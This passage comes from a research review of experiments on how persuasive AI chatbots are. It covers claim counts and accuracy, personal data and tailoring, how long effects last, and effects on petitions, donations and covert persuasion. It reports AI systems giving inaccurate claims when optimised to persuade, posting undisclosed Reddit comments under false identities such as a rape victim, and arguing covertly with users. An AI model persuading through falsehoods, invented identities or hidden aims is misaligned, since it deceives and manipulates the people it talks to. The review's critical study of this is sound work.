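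These results are hard to reconcile fully. The ratings measured how prominent sources and numbers were, not how many claims the chatbot made, and GPT-5 may have made many claims without being told to. Chatbots may be making more claims than they used to. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot given the instruction from the British experiments made 2.0 claims per message, up from 0.7 in those experiments, probably because it was a newer model. So telling a chatbot to use facts may no longer help much, even if facts still persuade people. A better test would vary the number of claims at random while keeping length and speed the same.

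It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A long list might be more likely to contain the one fact that matters to a particular reader, such as a tram stop outside her mother's clinic. Or readers may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without considering the items on it.

### When the claims are false

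Most of the chatbots' claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues had another AI model check them by searching the web, and it rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The version from seven months earlier was less persuasive and more accurate. The combination of methods estimated to be most persuasive would move people by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average chatbot in the experiments. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones that support its position.

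Vargiu and Nai point out that in the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though they had been instructed to be truthful.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* states the finding more strongly, saying that AIs are equally persuasive when they tell the truth and when they lie. The closest test of this is less conclusive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model given the ordinary instruction to use facts. But its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so the two versions were almost equally truthful.

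The later study gives better evidence, though it too is correlational. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. People who had received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their conversation partner had lied. They felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones.

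A persuader therefore doesn't need to lie, because true claims seem to work just as well as false ones. But a persuader who doesn't care about the truth loses nothing by getting facts wrong, at least within a single conversation. If a company trains a chatbot only to change minds, users' reactions won't make it more accurate, so the company would have to check the facts itself.

This is a problem for Mercier's view that people are good at detecting unreliable information. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a new one arrives about every 23 seconds, and few people could check them that quickly. Participants were free to reject what they read but had little chance to check it, and in practice the difference between persuasion and manipulation depends partly on whether people have that chance.

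### Information instead of charisma

The argument from leaders assumes that a machine could be as good with words as a great orator. The contest with debaters partly supports this. The AI was about as persuasive as coached debaters at human speed, and more persuasive at its own speed. But its measured advantage came from how much it could write, and there is no sign that its sentences were more stirring. It used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words didn't reduce its lead.

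Leaders, by contrast, often persuade people with little argument. The American state legislators' letters, for example, worked just as well without arguments. A chatbot has to rely on its arguments. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an AI argued against conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs, and it was about as persuasive to participants who were told it was a human expert as to those who weren't.

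Chatbots can evidently persuade people without a leader's reputation, but a bad reputation makes them less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased.

AI's advantage in volume also depends on the medium. People can read a 294-word message in little more than a minute, and the AI can have the next one ready as soon as they reply. In a spoken conversation, the AI and a human would each need about two minutes to say the same words.

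## Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

Suppose a chatbot is arguing for a new tram line to someone it knows is a 42-year-old nurse who votes Conservative. It could talk about getting home after a night shift and leave out the climate. If personal data makes AI more persuasive, this should persuade her more than the best argument the chatbot could make without knowing anything about her.

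A fair test compares the same AI with and without personal data, but many of the best-known results, including the most quoted figure, come from other comparisons.

### Matched against mismatched, again

The first experiments with language models resembled the earlier studies of advertising. In 2024 Sandra Matz, who had led the beauty-retailer study, and her colleagues asked GPT-3 to write iPhone advertisements for people with different personalities. Participants took a personality test and compared pairs of advertisements, such as one written for extraverts and one for introverts. More extraverted people tended to prefer the one for extraverts. The results were similar for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

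A language model therefore needed only a one-line instruction to write for a type of person, which used to take a copywriter. But the researchers again compared each matched advertisement only with its opposite, not with one good advertisement for everyone. They also measured which advertisement people preferred, and someone can prefer one advertisement without wanting the phone.

A newer test has the same gap and another problem. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to write one-line advertisements for an imaginary phone, aimed at people high in openness or high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry). They showed each of 400 people either one of these or one that a human had written for the same purpose. Very open people who saw GPT-3.5's advertisement for open people rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for everyone else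 who saw it. Worriers who saw GPT-3.5's advertisement for worriers gave lower ratings than everyone else who saw it, 3.77 compared with 4.15, though that difference could be due to chance.

These figures compare different people reading the same advertisement. Both results could arise just because open people are more enthusiastic about new phones, and worriers less so, whatever the advertisement says.

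Meguellati and colleagues ran a second experiment without any personal data. Newer models wrote advertisements using general methods of persuasion, such as expert endorsement, and an image generator illustrated them. Of 800 people who each chose between one of these advertisements and one made by humans, 59% chose the AI's. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the second shows that AI advertisements can beat human ones without using personal data.

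### What the 81.2% compares

The most widely cited evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debated online for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

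Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers estimated how much each kind of opponent raised the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side. The baseline was a human opponent who did not have the six facts.

| Opponent | Change in odds against the baseline |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% |
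| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% (could be chance) |
| Human with the six facts | −15.7% (could be chance) |

The 81.2% therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 isolates the second effect and gives 1.49, so personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%.

Even that estimate is very uncertain, because it compares two groups of only 150 people. The P value is 0.04, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in 25 if the data had no effect. The true gain could be close to zero, or the data could have doubled the odds.

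An increase in odds also sounds larger than the same change in percentage points. Suppose 30% of people agree with the opponent after debating a human who knows nothing about them, which means odds of 30 to 70. Raising those odds by 21.9% would bring agreement to about 34%, and raising them by 81.2% would bring it to about 44%. In this example, the personal data accounts for the increase from 34% to 44%.

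Later papers have made it less clear what the 81.2% is measured against. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first describe it correctly, as a gain over a human persuader without personal data. But when they explain the design of their own experiment, they don't mention the human, and say personalisation raises the odds by 81.2% over "a persuader operating without personalization data". A reader would naturally take that to mean the same AI without the data. They also used the 81.2% to decide how many participants to recruit. Using 49% in the same calculation would have more than doubled that number.

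They also report that GPT-4 had a "64.4% success rate" with personal data. In the original paper, that figure is how often personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human, not counting ties. It doesn't mean GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of the people it debated.

Dalmiere and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit. They gave GPT-4 the same six kinds of facts, plus a value each participant had called important, and asked it to write persuasive texts on ten political issues. Its texts changed people's views no more than neutral texts did. A small Llama model that was trained on persuasive arguments and given the same personal data changed them about three times as much. Every persuasive text was personalised, so the experiment can't show what the data added, but personal data was evidently not enough to make GPT-4's texts persuasive.

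The debate format may also explain part of the original result. Salvi and colleagues told participants which side to argue, regardless of their own views. On average, people ended up closer to the side they had argued for, except when they faced GPT-4 with personal data. Arguing for that side may have persuaded them. People don't have to spend ten minutes defending an assigned position in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

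The humans had to read the six facts about their opponent and write an argument in the same few minutes, with no extra time for the reading. Their poor use of the facts is therefore limited evidence about how well people can use personal data to persuade. A canvasser with a day to prepare might do better.

### Larger experiments found little

In larger experiments, giving an AI personal data has made it slightly more persuasive or made no difference. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had a language model write political messages tailored to individuals and found them little more persuasive than its untailored messages.

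Argyle and colleagues made a similar comparison in their study of conversations and single messages. GPT-4 wrote to people who disagreed with it about immigration or about how schools should handle controversial topics. Some people received a generic message, while others received one based on their age, sex, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, home town, party and ideology. GPT-4 was told not to mention any of these details openly. Both kinds of message moved opinions by a few points out of 100, and neither was clearly more persuasive.

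Each message went to just over 300 people in each experiment, enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points. The experiments therefore rule out the large benefits that some theories of persuasion predict, but they don't rule out a gain of 1 point. If a message normally moves people by 3 points, an extra point would still make it a third more persuasive.

There may have been so little difference because GPT-4 changed the presentation for each reader but mostly kept the argument. When the researchers had another model summarise each text's main argument in one sentence, the summaries of the generic and tailored messages overlapped heavily. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's personalised and impersonal arguments. They suspect that GPT-4 instead chose different issues to raise.

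The most precise estimate comes from the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who personalised their chatbots in three ways:

- They put the participant's starting opinion, and a written explanation of it, into the chatbot's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about the participant, such as age, ideology and party.
- They used all of this to train the model that picked the most persuasive reply at each turn.

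Averaged over all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, increasing it by about 5%. This was far less than the instruction to use facts and evidence had added, and no single personalisation method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

This is strong evidence that personal data can help, but not much, at least in a single conversation about policy. A campaign with a weak chatbot would gain more by improving the chatbot's instructions than by buying data.

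In Poland, the election experiments by Lin and colleagues tested a chatbot without personalisation. It changed which candidate people said they would vote for about as much as the personalised version did. The only clear difference was in whether supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski said they would vote at all. The personalised chatbot that favoured him made them 4.4 points more likely to say they would, compared with the one that favoured his rival. Without personalisation, this effect was 5.2 points smaller, so it disappeared.

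Personalisation may help to get a candidate's own supporters to the polls. But the effect on Trzaskowski's supporters was also 3.6 points smaller with a chatbot that avoided facts and 6.0 points smaller with one that was less specific. Since removing personalisation and these two quite different changes all seem to reduce the effect by similar amounts, the usual version may just have had an unusually good result with this group. Karol Nawrocki's supporters showed no such benefit from personalisation.

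### The cost of a wrong guess

A campaign that buys or infers personal data will be wrong about some people. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested the effect of such errors. Participants read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, half written by GPT-4.5 and half by humans, and could give away any part of a real ten-cent bonus.

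Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and the rest were tailored to someone unlike the reader. For example, a religious, right-wing man of 60 would read a post meant for a young, left-wing woman with no religion.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, the tailored posts raised no more money than the generic ones, and the wrongly tailored posts raised slightly less. In the second, with 642 people, each tailored post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for each generic post, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

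AI may have contributed little to this result. The 13.7% and 11.1% figures combine the human and AI posts. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first but brought in new human writers, who wrote the tailored posts for people like themselves and competed for a prize. Participants in the second experiment rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7, its generic posts at 4.94 and its wrongly tailored posts at 4.55.

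If those ratings are a fair guide, tailoring posts with GPT-4.5 would not have helped a charity and could have hurt it if its data were wrong. The experiment exaggerates the likely harm because its mismatched posts were wrong about all four traits, while a company's data would more often be wrong about one or two. Still, the results fit the earlier finding that a mismatched message can do more harm than a matched one does good.

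### Data that people did not offer

In most of these experiments, people filled in a questionnaire about themselves. A company or a government would more often collect their data without asking. Two experiments came closer to this, one on a public forum and one with a headset.

*Can AI Change Your View?* describes the first, which a team from the University of Zurich ran on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted comments under 1,061 of these posts without telling anyone that an AI had written them.

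The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third version was trained on comments that had won deltas. For every post, the AI drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best one.

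The personalised comments received a delta 18.0% of the time and the generic ones 16.8%. If the groups were about the same size, chance could easily produce a gap of several percentage points in either direction, so the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether the personal data helped. Comments from the version trained on successful comments received a delta only 9.0% of the time.

The result that attracted attention was the comparison with human comments, which won a delta only 2.7% of the time. This makes the AI look about six times as persuasive. But the team didn't assign posts at random to human or AI commenters. The human figure includes hasty replies, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16. The team also left out posts that required recent knowledge.

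People deleted so many posts that the team could analyse only 478 of the 1,061. If people are more likely to delete a post after a reply they dislike, the remaining posts will make the replies look more successful than they were. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have also asked for arguments against their opinion, unlike most people who see political messages online.

The experiment was also unethical. The people the AI argued with had not agreed to take part, and they didn't know that software was guessing their ethnicity and politics from what they had written elsewhere. In some comments, the AI took on false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. This happened even though the university's ethics committee had approved the study and a researcher checked each comment before it was posted. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over.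 They complained to the university, and the team agreed not to publish the full study.

The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. A reader who is persuaded by someone falsely claiming to have survived a rape may be responding to the claimed experience rather than the argument, which is manipulation as the term is used here.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of heart rate and pupil size, which most people can't hide. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured both, and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held in at most two sentences at a time. In two of the conversations, the chatbot also received the measurements after each reply, with instructions to infer the person's state of mind and adapt its tone. Participants didn't learn that it could use these signals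 until halfway through.

During the hidden half, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had their signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all the conversations, the signals were associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale towards the chatbot's position. People moved towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

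An effect this large is hard to believe. On a scale from 0 to 100, it would be a shift of 9.5 points, more than the 8.5 points Hackenburg and colleagues found for an entire conversation with an impersonal chatbot. Small experiments often produce exaggerated estimates, because with only 24 people, a difference has to be large to be distinguished from chance variation.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because the chatbot without the signals didn't get the instruction to adapt either. The chatbot with both asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, which might be more persuasive no matter whose heart rate it was reading. The researchers could test this by giving the chatbot signals recorded from somebody else. If it were just as persuasive, the person's own signals would not have been the reason.

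### Why the gain is usually small

There are two main explanations for these results, and they lead to different expectations about future AI.

One possible explanation is that a good general argument leaves little for personal data to add. If the best reason to build the tram is that it will halve most people's journey to work, that is probably the best reason to give both the nurse and a retired builder's daughter who drives to the same hospital. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small gain they found as a sign that people differ only a little in which messages persuade them. The overlap between GPT-4's generic and tailored arguments also fits this explanation.

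A chatbot that makes many claims in one reply has less need to choose the right one for each reader. It can mention journey times, night shifts, parking and air quality, and readers can pick out what matters to them. Personal data should therefore be more useful when there is room for only one point. Experiments comparing personalised with impersonal AI give some support to this idea.

| Experiment | What the AI knew | Room to argue | Extra effect of personal data |
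|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six background facts | One or two sentences per stage | Odds about 49% higher |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Two sentences per turn | 0.57 points out of 7, including the effect of the instruction |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age group, sex, politics, religiosity | 280 characters | None, then 2.6% of the bonus (human and AI posts combined) |
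| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Five guessed facts | One forum comment | 1.2 percentage points (could be chance) |
| Argyle and colleagues | About a dozen background facts | One message | No clear difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and up to nine facts | A full conversation | 0.43 points out of 100 |

The two largest benefits from personal data came from experiments that limited the AI to a sentence or two at a time. But these experiments also had the fewest people in the relevant comparison, so chance and exaggeration could explain the pattern just as well. A researcher could settle this by varying message length and personal data separately in one large experiment. If message length is the reason, personal data will matter more for advertisements than for chatbots, the opposite of what people usually fear.

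The other explanation is that the profiles contained too little information. Matz and Jacob Teeny have argued that tailoring by language models works only under some conditions, so a failure with one kind of profile doesn't show that the method fails in general. Salvi and colleagues expect stronger effects from information about personality and moral values. Argyle and colleagues, despite their own results, think some hard-to-get fact about a person might make a difference.

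This is plausible, because background facts are a poor guide to why someone holds an opinion. Two 42-year-old nurses who vote Conservative might both oppose the tram, one because she thinks it will cost too much and the other because the works will close her brother's shop for a year. An AI given only the usual profile would send them the same message. If the profile included the brother's shop, the AI could start the second nurse's message with the compensation scheme for shopkeepers.

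The British experiments are the best evidence against the thin-profile explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots what participants had written about their own reasons, which the nurses' ages and votes leave out. This still added less than a point to the chatbots' persuasive effect. The results for personality data are not much better, since the studies that found a benefit mostly compared matched messages with mismatched ones. The explanation could also become impossible to refute if its supporters respond to every disappointing result by asking for more data.

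That explanation is still plausible, though, because a few sentences written for a survey are very different from what someone tells a chatbot over a year about their debts, their marriage and the people they admire. For a single argument about policy, the evidence favours the first explanation, but it doesn't settle how persuasive an AI could be with that kind of knowledge, or on a more personal subject.

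### What a chatbot learns as it talks

A chatbot can tailor its message to someone without having a file on them. If the second nurse says she is worried about her brother's shop, the chatbot can bring up the compensation scheme in its next reply. What she tells it is better data than any broker sells, and she can correct the chatbot if it misunderstands.

The "impersonal" chatbots in the conversation experiments could all adapt to each person's replies, so those experiments measured what prior data adds to that adaptation. A small gain might mean either that adapting to people hardly matters or that the chatbot learned most of what it needed from the first few replies. In the second case, a law that kept companies from using stored personal data would do little to make their chatbots less persuasive.

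We can't tell which is right from the advantage of conversation over a single message, because that advantage may come from the extra text. A better test would give some participants their own conversation with the chatbot and show others the chatbot's side of a conversation with someone else who started from the same opinion. Both groups would read the same number of words on the same subject, but only the first would get answers to what they had said. Even then, talking might hold people's attention better than reading, so the difference between the groups would be an upper limit on the effect of adapting to each person.

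### Testing months of chat history

None of the experiments described here gave an AI a long record of someone's private conversations. The Reddit team started with up to 100 posts and comments per person, but its software reduced them to five facts before the AI wrote anything. The AI therefore didn't see anything the posts revealed about how a person reasons or which arguments had persuaded them before.

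A proper test would need volunteers willing to let researchers use months of their chats. All of them would talk to the same model about the same subjects, with the same limits on length and speed. The researchers would decide at random whether the model saw the person's own history, a short list of background facts about them, a stranger's history or nothing. The stranger's history is a control, because a model might write differently whenever it has a long text to draw on. If a stranger's chats made the model as persuasive as the person's own chats did, knowledge of the person could not explain the effect.

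The test would also have to separate the effect of personal data from the effect of trust. Someone who has relied on an assistant for a year may believe it more readily, even if it has no record of what they told it. So the researchers would need to vary independently whether people think they are talking to their usual assistant and whether the model can see their history. If people believed the usual assistant more even without the history, the added persuasion would come from the relationship, as it did for Father Coughlin, who knew nothing about most of his listeners individually.

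Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, by the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × s²/d²

people, where s is the standard deviation of their final opinions after allowing for where they started. If s is 20 points, detecting a 2-point benefit from chat history takes about 1,600 people in each group. Detecting a benefit of 0.43 points, the average in the British experiments, takes about 34,000.

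AI companies could run this test much more easily than universities, because they already hold the conversations. They could also run it without telling the participants, as the Zurich team did. A study of volunteers might overstate how persuasive AI would be to everyone else, because people who agree to hand over a year of private chats probably trust AI more than most.

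## Do changed opinions last and lead to action?

Most chatbot experiments asked people for their opinion within minutes of the conversation, but a campaign needs people to vote, give money or turn up to a meeting, often weeks later.

Suppose voters rate two candidates on a scale from 0 (full support for the first) to 100 (full support for the second). If a chatbot moves a voter from 20 to 30, she will probably still vote for the first candidate, but a move from 45 to 55 might change her vote.

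The number of votes that a shift in opinion changes therefore depends on how many people are near the middle. If voters are spread evenly along the scale, moving them all by 10 points takes 10% of them past the midpoint. If 80% of them are below 20 or above 80 and the rest are spread evenly in between, the same shift takes only about 3% of voters past the midpoint.

A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* noted that someone's rating can move from 100 to 98 without any real change of opinion. The researchers agreed and pointed to the changes in how people said they would vote, which were small in the United States but larger in Canada and Poland.

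A chatbot can also affect an election by getting a candidate's supporters to vote. Lin and colleagues told each chatbot to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and discourage opponents from voting. Harris supporters rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher, out of 100, after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking with the pro-Trump one, and the reverse was true of Trump supporters. The chatbots did not detectably discourage opponents from voting.

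These are only statements about what people intended to do. The researchers told participants about the experiment before election day to avoid affecting the election result, and they did not measure whether anyone voted differently.

### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether chatbots can get people to act, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions, such as one to protect trees and one against facial recognition, while a control group chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

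The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used a new set of persuasion strategies. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. The control group had not discussed the petition's subject with anyone, so a leaflet or a human volunteer might have had some of the same effect.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight strategies, which could also be chance.

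The correlation in the first experiment is based on only 15 averages, however, so the true value could be anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. The range for the second experiment is even wider. Both correlations also compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

The results for factual arguments are more convincing. In the first experiment, chatbots told to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots given other instructions. But they raised the signing rate by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, using facts about the issue was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures. The table shows this strategy and the three that did best.

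| What the chatbot did | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Helped people plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Led people from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Gave facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies were stirring up emotion, describing the person as someone who acts on their values, asking them to imagine regretting inaction, and explaining what one person's action achieves. All eight strategies raised signing substantially, so having the conversation mattered more than the choice of strategy.

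Helping someone plan when to sign gives them no new reason to support the cause, but it may be what someone who already agrees needs in order to act. The chatbots affected signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, and affected opinions mainly among those who didn't. This fits the American election results, in which chatbots made only supporters of the candidate they argued for more likely to say they would vote.

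In these experiments, the chatbots seem to have prompted action mostly by mobilising people who already agreed, rather than by changing people's opinions. That is useful to a campaign with many inactive supporters, but much less useful to one that most people oppose.

### Giving away a small bonus

In their study comparing AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested fundraising. Participants had a typed conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

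The canvassers raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 6.6 percentage points (about 7p per person) and Claude raised it by 21.3 points (about 21p), compared with a control group that had chatted about something else. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and donors gave about 13p more.

The facts that evidently worked here were about what the money would do, not how serious the problem was. The experiment tested only one strategy and one charity, so we can't tell from it whether another approach would have raised more.

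The stakes in the experiment were small. The canvassing firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36.50 each, while participants could give at most £1, which they had only just received and had not planned to spend. They could have kept the money, so giving it away was a real choice. But someone who gives up 21p of a windfall might refuse to set up a monthly payment, and would be even less likely to lose a day's wages for a political cause.

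The petition experiments give some idea of how chatbots affect actions that require more money or effort. When the bonus was £2 or £4, a conversation raised donations by only 12p. Participants could also earn money for the organisation by clicking the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot clicked 2.3 more times on average, but that difference could have been due to chance when the child poverty petition was excluded. The chatbots were trying to get signatures, not clicks, so this only hints that they are less effective when an action takes effort.

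Researchers can also test whether people mean what they choose by offering them money instead. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored product even though the researchers had told them that the chatbot would promote some products. Participants could then keep their choice or take cash. Those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade valued their choice at least as highly as people who had chosen freely, so they probably hadn't chosen just to be polite.

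### What remains after a month

In the British experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, so a 9-point shift would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points.

Lin and colleagues followed up with their American participants after more than a month and estimated that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained. If the effect had disappeared in the 16% who didn't return, the figure would be about a quarter. Vargiu and Nai see the remaining third as evidence that the initial changes shouldn't be dismissed as volatile and inconsequential.

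The researchers made that estimate by taking the change in each person's rating just after the conversation and calculating how much of it remained at the follow-up. They used this method instead of an ordinary comparison between the two groups because their simulations showed that such a comparison often misses a small lasting effect.

Their method can also show a lasting effect where there is none. Suppose a man whose real position is 50 carelessly answers 46 before the conversation, then answers 50 afterwards and again a month later. The chatbot would appear to have changed his opinion lastingly, although it had no effect on him.

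When the researchers compared the groups in the ordinary way, about 26% of the original effect on candidate preference remained. The remaining effect was less than 1 point out of 100 and could be due to chance. The share of people who intended to vote for Harris still differed by 3 percentage points between the groups, but the share who intended to vote for Trump did not differ.

Effects appear more durable in experiments with shorter follow-ups. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), talking with an AI made people readier to accept that they might be wrong. The measured effect was the same size two weeks later, but the estimate is imprecise enough that nearly half of the effect could have faded. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports effects after two weeks, but it had only about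 50 participants and the result was barely distinguishable from chance. Two weeks is too short to show whether an opinion will last until an election several months away.

### What remains after ten months

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back, and 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed policies rated those policies again. They did so five to ten months after their conversations, typically ten. The table shows how far the persuaders had shifted these participants' opinions, in points out of 100, with the plausible range for the later figures.

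| | Just after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

The people who had been asked to donate received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it these people gave away.

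AI had therefore lost about 85% of its effect on opinions. A campaign that held these conversations in January would have little effect on a November election. Kalla and Broockman similarly found that the effects of early canvassing fade before people vote. The campaign could wait until the last week, but so could its opponents. Fading matters a great deal to anyone who needs followers for years, but it matters less when people can act immediately, since a signature stays on a petition even if the signer loses interest.

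It is still surprising that a 14-minute typed conversation with a stranger had any effect ten months later. The remaining 1.9 points are more than the immediate effect of a typical American campaign advertisement on how people rate a candidate, although opinions about policies are probably easier to change than ratings of candidates.

The effect also did not fade at a steady rate. GPT-4o's effect shrank by about 60% in one month. If AI's 12.9-point effect had shrunk by 60% every month, about a tenth of a point would have remained after five months and almost nothing after ten. Part of the effect may therefore disappear within weeks while a smaller part lasts much longer, though this inference compares experiments that used different models.

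Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattention or by people telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may have been politeness from the start.

They also considered whether opinions changed by AI would fade faster than those changed by humans, because people had less time to think critically about AI's long, rapid messages. They found no sign of this. About 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, but the human figure is so uncertain that the real shares could be the same. The researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance, and nearly a third of participants did not return, though AI's lead remained after they adjusted for this.

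### Why repeated conversations may not add up

People who use chatbots talk to them many times, but an experiment with one conversation can't show what effect later conversations have. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations assumes that each has the same effect.

The effect of one conversation doesn't show how the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Suppose a first conversation moves people's opinions by 10 points and 40% of any change is left after a month. If each monthly conversation works as well as the first, the total change will be 14 points after the second and will level off at nearly 17. If each adds only half as much as the one before, because the chatbot has already used its best arguments, the total will fall to 9 points after the second, about 6 after the third and less than 4 after the fourth. If repetition instead helps people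 remember the arguments, as it does when they learn a language, more than 40% might survive each month and the total could rise well above 17.

A user's trust in a chatbot may grow over months of good advice, but over that time the user also has more chances to catch a false claim or hear the other side's answer. Users who find the chatbot pushy will stop using it, so a study of those who kept using it would overstate its effect on everyone else.

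*Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on some of this, from 770 Italians who each had four rounds of persuasive conversations. The paper predicts that repetition will affect how people see the AI and how certain they are of their beliefs to different degrees. An eight-week trial, described in the next section, tested repeated exposure more directly. To learn whether the effects add up, researchers would need to randomly vary the number of conversations and the time between them, then question everyone again months after the last one, including those who had stopped talking to the chatbot.

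## Does AI persuasion work outside paid surveys?

Most people open a chatbot to get something done, such as writing a letter or planning a week's meals. A company that wanted its chatbot to change their politics would have to interrupt them or wait until they mentioned the subject. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the second approach in a field experiment with 3,160 people, whom he randomly assigned to three groups:

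- The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
- The second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

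If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance could easily produce a difference of 0.034 standard deviations. By a rough calculation that ignores people's starting views, the true effect of the covert chatbot could be zero or as high as 0.12, which would still be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

### What the covert trial leaves open

People in the first group received more arguments the more often they discussed the policy. Suppose only one user in ten ever brought it up, and the chatbot moved those users by 0.36 standard deviations, as much as an open conversation would. The average effect across all users would then be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. But the average would be about the same if everyone had brought up the policy every week and the covert arguments had hardly worked.

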